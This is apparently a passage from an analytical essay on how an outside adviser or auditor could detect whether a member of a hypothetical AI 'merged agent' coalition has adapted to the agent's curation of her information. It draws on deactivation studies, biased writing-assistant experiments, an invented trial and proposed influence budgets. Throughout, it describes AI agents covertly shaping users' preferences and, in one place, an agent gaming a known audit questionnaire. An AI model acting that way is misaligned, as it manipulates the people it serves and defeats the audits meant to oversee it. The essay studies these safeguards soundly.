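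Letting anyone enforce such instructions against competent members would also be risky. A rule that let Ines tell her sister to ignore a later wish to stay would also let an enthusiastic recruit tell the merged agent to ignore a later wish to leave. Coalitions would have a strong incentive to put that second instruction in their standard terms.

A more modest directive would avoid this. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* lists independent review among the safeguards that future trials should include. Ines could have asked only for such a review, requiring the coalition to pay an outside adviser to go through the note with her once both conditions held. At forty-four she might consider this a waste of time, but she would still be free to stay.

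## How to tell whether a member's contentment is adapted

An adviser who went through the old note with Ines would find it hard to tell whether she had adapted, because she would say she was happy whether or not she had. To learn more, the adviser has to find or create a different situation and see whether the wish to stay changes with it. The adviser could compare Ines with people who never joined, have her live outside for a while, tell her how her preference arose, or let her talk to someone who gains nothing from her answer. Nobody has tried any of this with a merged agent, but researchers have run related trials with Facebook, chatbots and writing assistants.

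### Comparing members with people outside

The adviser could look for restorers who resembled Ines at thirty-four but never joined, and ask both them and the members to rank membership, a shared workshop and working alone. If most members put membership first and most outsiders put the workshop first, their circumstances have probably shaped what they want.

But the people who joined may have cared less about choosing their work to begin with. A coalition with more applicants than places could deal with this by drawing lots, so that winners and losers differ only by chance at the start. Even then, the members might prefer membership because they have learned what it is like.

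To separate learning from adaptation, it might help to ask about two freedoms, one that membership takes away and one that it doesn't. Members can't choose their commissions, but suppose they can choose where to live. If Ines has learned that she likes having things arranged for her, she should care less about both freedoms than she used to. If she has lost interest only in choosing her commissions, adaptation is somewhat more likely, though she might simply find assigned work more pleasant than an assigned flat.

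Comparing new members with long-standing ones would be easier but more misleading, because average contentment can rise when less contented members leave. Suppose half of a hundred recruits rate their contentment at 4 out of 10 and half at 8, for an average of 6. If 30 of the less contented recruits leave over ten years and everyone else's rating stays the same, the average among those who remain is about 6.9.

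### A period outside

Ines could also live outside for some months, with an agent of her own, while the coalition held her place open. The adviser would ask her before and after how much money she would want for staying out an extra month. If the sum fell a lot, her attachment to membership probably depended partly on being a member.

Economists have done this with Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with family and friends than people who kept their accounts, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. Afterward, they put a lower value on Facebook and went on using it much less.

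A common way to measure a service's worth is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Allcott and colleagues suggest that if this sum falls once users have given up the service, their original answer may have overstated how much they benefited from it. The price Ines would demand for leaving the coalition might likewise overstate what she gets from it.

A shorter trial seemed to show the opposite. In *The economic effects of Facebook* (2019), Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues asked more than 1,765 people in 2017 how much a week of Facebook was worth to them, which came to $67. They then kept a random part of the group off it for a week. These people reported being less depressed and did healthier things with their time, yet the results suggest they valued Facebook more afterwards. Mosquera and colleagues think these people may have missed the information, or that Facebook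 may be addictive.

If the adviser gave Ines only one week outside, she might likewise come back keener on membership than before. She would spend most of that week on paperwork and have no customers. The two experiments differed in their participants and timing as well as in the length of the break, so the length may not explain why people wanted the service more after one week without it and less after four.

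These trials imply at least that how much people value a service can depend on whether they have been using it lately. It is harder to say that Facebook's users had adapted, because they could always quit, and those who quit for four weeks may have learned that life offline was better than they had expected. They may also have adapted to the break itself by deciding that Facebook was never very good. If so, their interest should have revived once they could log in again. Their use stayed low, which counts a little against that explanation, though they may just have formed new habits.

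The changes in well-being can be too small for any one person to notice. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, studied six-week breaks before the 2020 election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram, compared with control groups who left for only the first week.

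The closest trial with AI used a similar design. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to do without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Everyone had to agree to a break, which made it less likely that one group would drop out or try to give the answers the researchers wanted. Although most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, not for company, the longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one, and the difference was still there two weeks later. Some participants had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

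Zhao and colleagues didn't ask what ChatGPT was worth to people before and after, so the trial can't show whether they came to want it less. But several details would matter to anyone planning a trial for Ines:

- Participants who had taken the longer break said two weeks later that they were using AI less than the control group was. The logs that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The adviser should therefore watch what Ines does as well as ask her.
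- Their sense of autonomy and competence was no higher than the control group's on the last day of the break, but it was higher two weeks later. An interview on Ines's last day outside could come too soon.
- Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, while hours of use per day made no difference. Ten years of membership might therefore matter more than how often Ines consults the agent.
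- Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week took part. Members who can't imagine leaving are the ones the adviser would most like to test, and they would probably refuse.

Ines would need much longer than two weeks, because she would have to find customers and relearn how to quote a price. But a longer stay outside would also give her more time to adapt to being there.

### Telling her how her preference arose

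The adviser could instead give Ines a record of what the agent had shown her, what it had left out and why, then ask whether she still wanted to stay. If she no longer did, her wish had probably depended on influence she couldn't see. If she still wanted to stay, we might conclude that the influence had done no harm.

Two experiments with AI writing assistants, involving 2,582 people, give a reason to doubt that conclusion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about issues such as the death penalty with an AI that made biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Most did not notice the bias, and The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced." Telling people about the bias, before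 or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Ines could therefore read the whole record, believe it and still want to stay because of what the agent had done. In Neuroscience News's *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci called the result surprising because warnings and debriefings had worked against misinformation in earlier research. Corrections also worked in the conspiracy experiments described earlier, where the AI rebutted its own false claims. Telling people they were influenced may do much less than giving them the arguments and facts they missed. If so, the adviser should bring news of the shared workshop along with the record.

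Disclosure can also make people reject a choice for the wrong reason. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of this group who kept their book fell by 5.0 percentage points, about as much as in the groups that had known nothing. The warned group had little left to learn, so annoyance probably caused some of the fall. The share of people who kept their book fell by 3.2 points even where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, which had barely affected what people chose.

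Some members might turn against the coalition because the record was unpleasant to read, even if the curation had made no difference to them. The adviser could show other members a record about something harmless, such as how the agent picked their holiday reading, and see whether they turned against that too.

It also matters where and how the adviser asks. Many theories say that what counts is what a person would want if she were calm and fully informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions themselves reflect preferences, and that some people feel their true wants emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Ines might trust what she feels at the members' summer party more than what she concludes in an office. The adviser could ask her in both places, and worry if her answers differed.

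### An adviser with no stake, and an invented trial

An adviser with no stake receives the same pay whether Ines stays or leaves, and has sources of information that don't pass through the merged agent. Over several conversations, the adviser would describe good and bad lives inside and outside the coalition, and then ask what she wants.

Hearing about the workshop would change Ines's mind if she had only been misinformed, but if she had adapted, her interest might not return until the other restorers offered her the place. The adviser is therefore better at finding ignorance than adaptation. An adviser who has no stake but thinks self-employment is nobler than assigned work might also talk members into leaving without meaning to.

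To see how hard this is to rule out, imagine a trial with 2,000 randomly chosen members. Half of them have six conversations with an outside adviser, and the other half carry on as usual. At the start, 4% of each group wish to leave. Three months later it is 19% of those who had the adviser and 5% of the control group. The control group's rise of one point is roughly what would have happened anyway, so the effect of the adviser is

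(19 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 14 percentage points.

With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is only about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But the result could still reflect the adviser's persuasion, because the advised members spent six conversations thinking about whether to leave, which the control group did not do. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that even asking people what they want helps shape their answer.

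A third group of members would help. They would receive the same facts the adviser used, but in a plain document with nobody to talk to. The table gives two results this group might produce.

| Group | Wish to leave before | After, if the facts matter most | After, if the adviser matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Talks to the adviser | 4% | 19% | 19% |
| Gets the facts only | 4% | 17% | 7% |

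The facts alone would account for 12 of the 14 points if 17% of the third group wished to leave, but only 2 if 7% did. The lower figure would be a reason to suspect persuasion but wouldn't prove it, because a conversation can help people understand facts that they would skim in a document. The adviser and the merged agent could each choose half of the facts and check the other's half for errors.

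An equally skilled adviser could also make the case for staying to the 190 advised members who now want to leave. If most of them changed their minds again, their answers would seem to depend on whom they had talked to last. A fresh group would be less useful for this test, because only 4% wish to leave and that share has little room to fall. The researchers should also ask everyone again after six months, since the effects of AI persuasion have faded in other experiments.

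Even if the facts explained the whole change, the trial would not show that 14% of members had adapted, because those who changed their minds after reading a document were probably misinformed. The most thoroughly adapted members may be among the 81% who still didn't wish to leave, along with members who have good reasons to stay.

### Limits on influence

All these tests come after the agent has had its effect. The per-step limit δ and total budget B that Kanwal and Tran propose would restrict the effect in advance. Both apply to gₜ, the distance in period t between what a person can be expected to want under the agent and under the influence baseline:

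gₜ ≤ δ for every t, and g₀ + g₁ + … + g_T ≤ B.

δ limits how far a member's wants may be from the baseline in any period, because gₜ in the formula is her whole distance from it, including any change left over from earlier periods. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but it doesn't prevent sudden changes. Suppose that a period is a year, δ is 2 and B is 12. An agent could move Ines by 2 in her first year, however suddenly, and keep her there without ever breaking the per-step limit. But the distance of 2 counts against the budget every year, so the budget would run out after six years, and in the seventh her wants would have to be back at the baseline.

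The budget does catch slow changes. If the agent moved Ines by 0.2 a year, she would be 2 away from the baseline after ten years, and the total would be 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11, nearly the whole budget. To catch sudden changes too, the coalition could limit how much gₜ may rise from one year to the next. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares expected wants. If the agent were equally likely to make Ines much keener on membership or much less keen, the distance could be zero.

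Such limits are attractive as a safeguard because an auditor could enforce them without deciding whether Ines's contentment is genuine, and a careful agent would have to stop well before it had changed her completely. But the auditor would have to measure her wants. When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. For example, Ines could answer the same twenty questions about imaginary jobs every year. If the agent knew the questions, however, it could change her other wants without affecting her answers.

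### Choosing a baseline after decades

The auditor would also need to know what Ines would have wanted without the agent. This might not be too hard a year after she joined, because her old delegate's records would be recent and many people like her would still be outside the coalition. After thirty years, the records would describe a much younger person in a different economy. Adela joined at twenty, so she had hardly any adult wants to project from.

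Suppose an auditor measures how much people want to have their work assigned, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ines scored 2 when she joined and scores 8 now. People of her age who never joined score 5, perhaps because everyone has grown used to AI agents. Her score is now 6 points from her earlier score but only 3 from theirs. If δ is 4, the agent has broken the limit when the baseline is her earlier score, but not when it is the score of people who never joined.

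The two baselines measure different things, so better measurement wouldn't settle this. Ines's score when she joined doesn't account for changes she would have gone through anyway. The outsiders' score includes the coalitions' effects on life outside, such as taking most of the customers. A forecast of her wants might avoid both problems, but the merged agent has the best data for making one, and it would benefit from a forecast close to her current wants.

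The baseline is also sometimes a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention isn't enough when their preferences were already becoming harmful, as in addiction. If Ines would have worked herself ill by forty, an agent that kept her close to that baseline would not be protecting her.

The coalition could avoid some of this by planning for it from the start. It could ask new members for permission to select some of them by lot, and have an independent editor choose what those members read about life outside. Their wants could then be compared with the other members' for as long as the coalition lasted. Since both groups would live and work together, the comparison would measure the effect of curation, not of membership as a whole. That is a limitation, but curation is the part for which the agent is most clearly responsible.

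### Support for her decision

The tests so far are meant to find influence and remove it. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that this is a mistake in medicine, where doctors often try to give patients the facts and then leave them to decide alone. People depend on others even to work out what their own values mean. Someone may be sure she values equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires, and fill in the details by talking with people she trusts and watching what they do. If a doctor separates her from those people, her decision may express her values less well.

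For the same reason, Wilkinson and Levy reject a common test under which a patient's decision is not her own if she would have decided differently without a certain influence. A wife may change her mind about surgery after talking to her husband, and the decision can still be hers. Whether it is hers depends on the kind of influence and what it means in her life. Likewise, even if curation alone had kept 14% of members in the invented trial from wishing to leave, somebody would still have to show that it was a bad kind of influence, for example because it was disloyal.

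They recommend that doctors ask patients whom they usually consult about big decisions, suggest talking to those people, and let patients take the consent form home and return it later. A doctor can also ask whether anyone is pressuring the patient. The patient can refuse all this help. The helpers should share her values and respect her enough to listen.

Much of this would be good for Ines, but taking the form home would put her back among people who are almost all members. If she values independence but isn't sure what it requires, they will fill in the details, and the merged agent has chosen much of what they read. Wilkinson and Levy admit that the same friend or relative may help one patient to think and stop another from thinking, and that one must know the patient's life very well to tell which is happening. The merged agent knows Ines's life that well, but it shouldn't decide which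 of her friends are good for her.

If everyone who might advise a member belonged to some coalition, she would have to choose among imperfect helpers. Members of a rival coalition would be frank about her coalition's faults, but they might want to recruit her, and they would be less likely to question whether anyone should belong to a coalition at all. Former members have lived both inside and outside a coalition, but they are probably less happy with membership than average. An AI adviser that belonged to no coalition would be cheap and patient, and Wilkinson and Levy think language models could help patients find information and deliberate. But if nearly everyone were a member, such an adviser would learn about life outside mostly from the writing of people whose reading a merged agent had selected.

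A government could also pay a few people to stay out of every coalition and advise members. Some countries do something similar for organ donation, requiring an independent person to interview donors and check that nobody has pressured them. The advisers would know membership only from the outside, and they might be unusual people if hardly anyone else lived outside a coalition. Ines could make up for that by bringing a friend from the coalition who knows her well and is willing to argue with her. The friend would understand what she cares about, and the adviser would know whether anyone nearby had a workshop to share.
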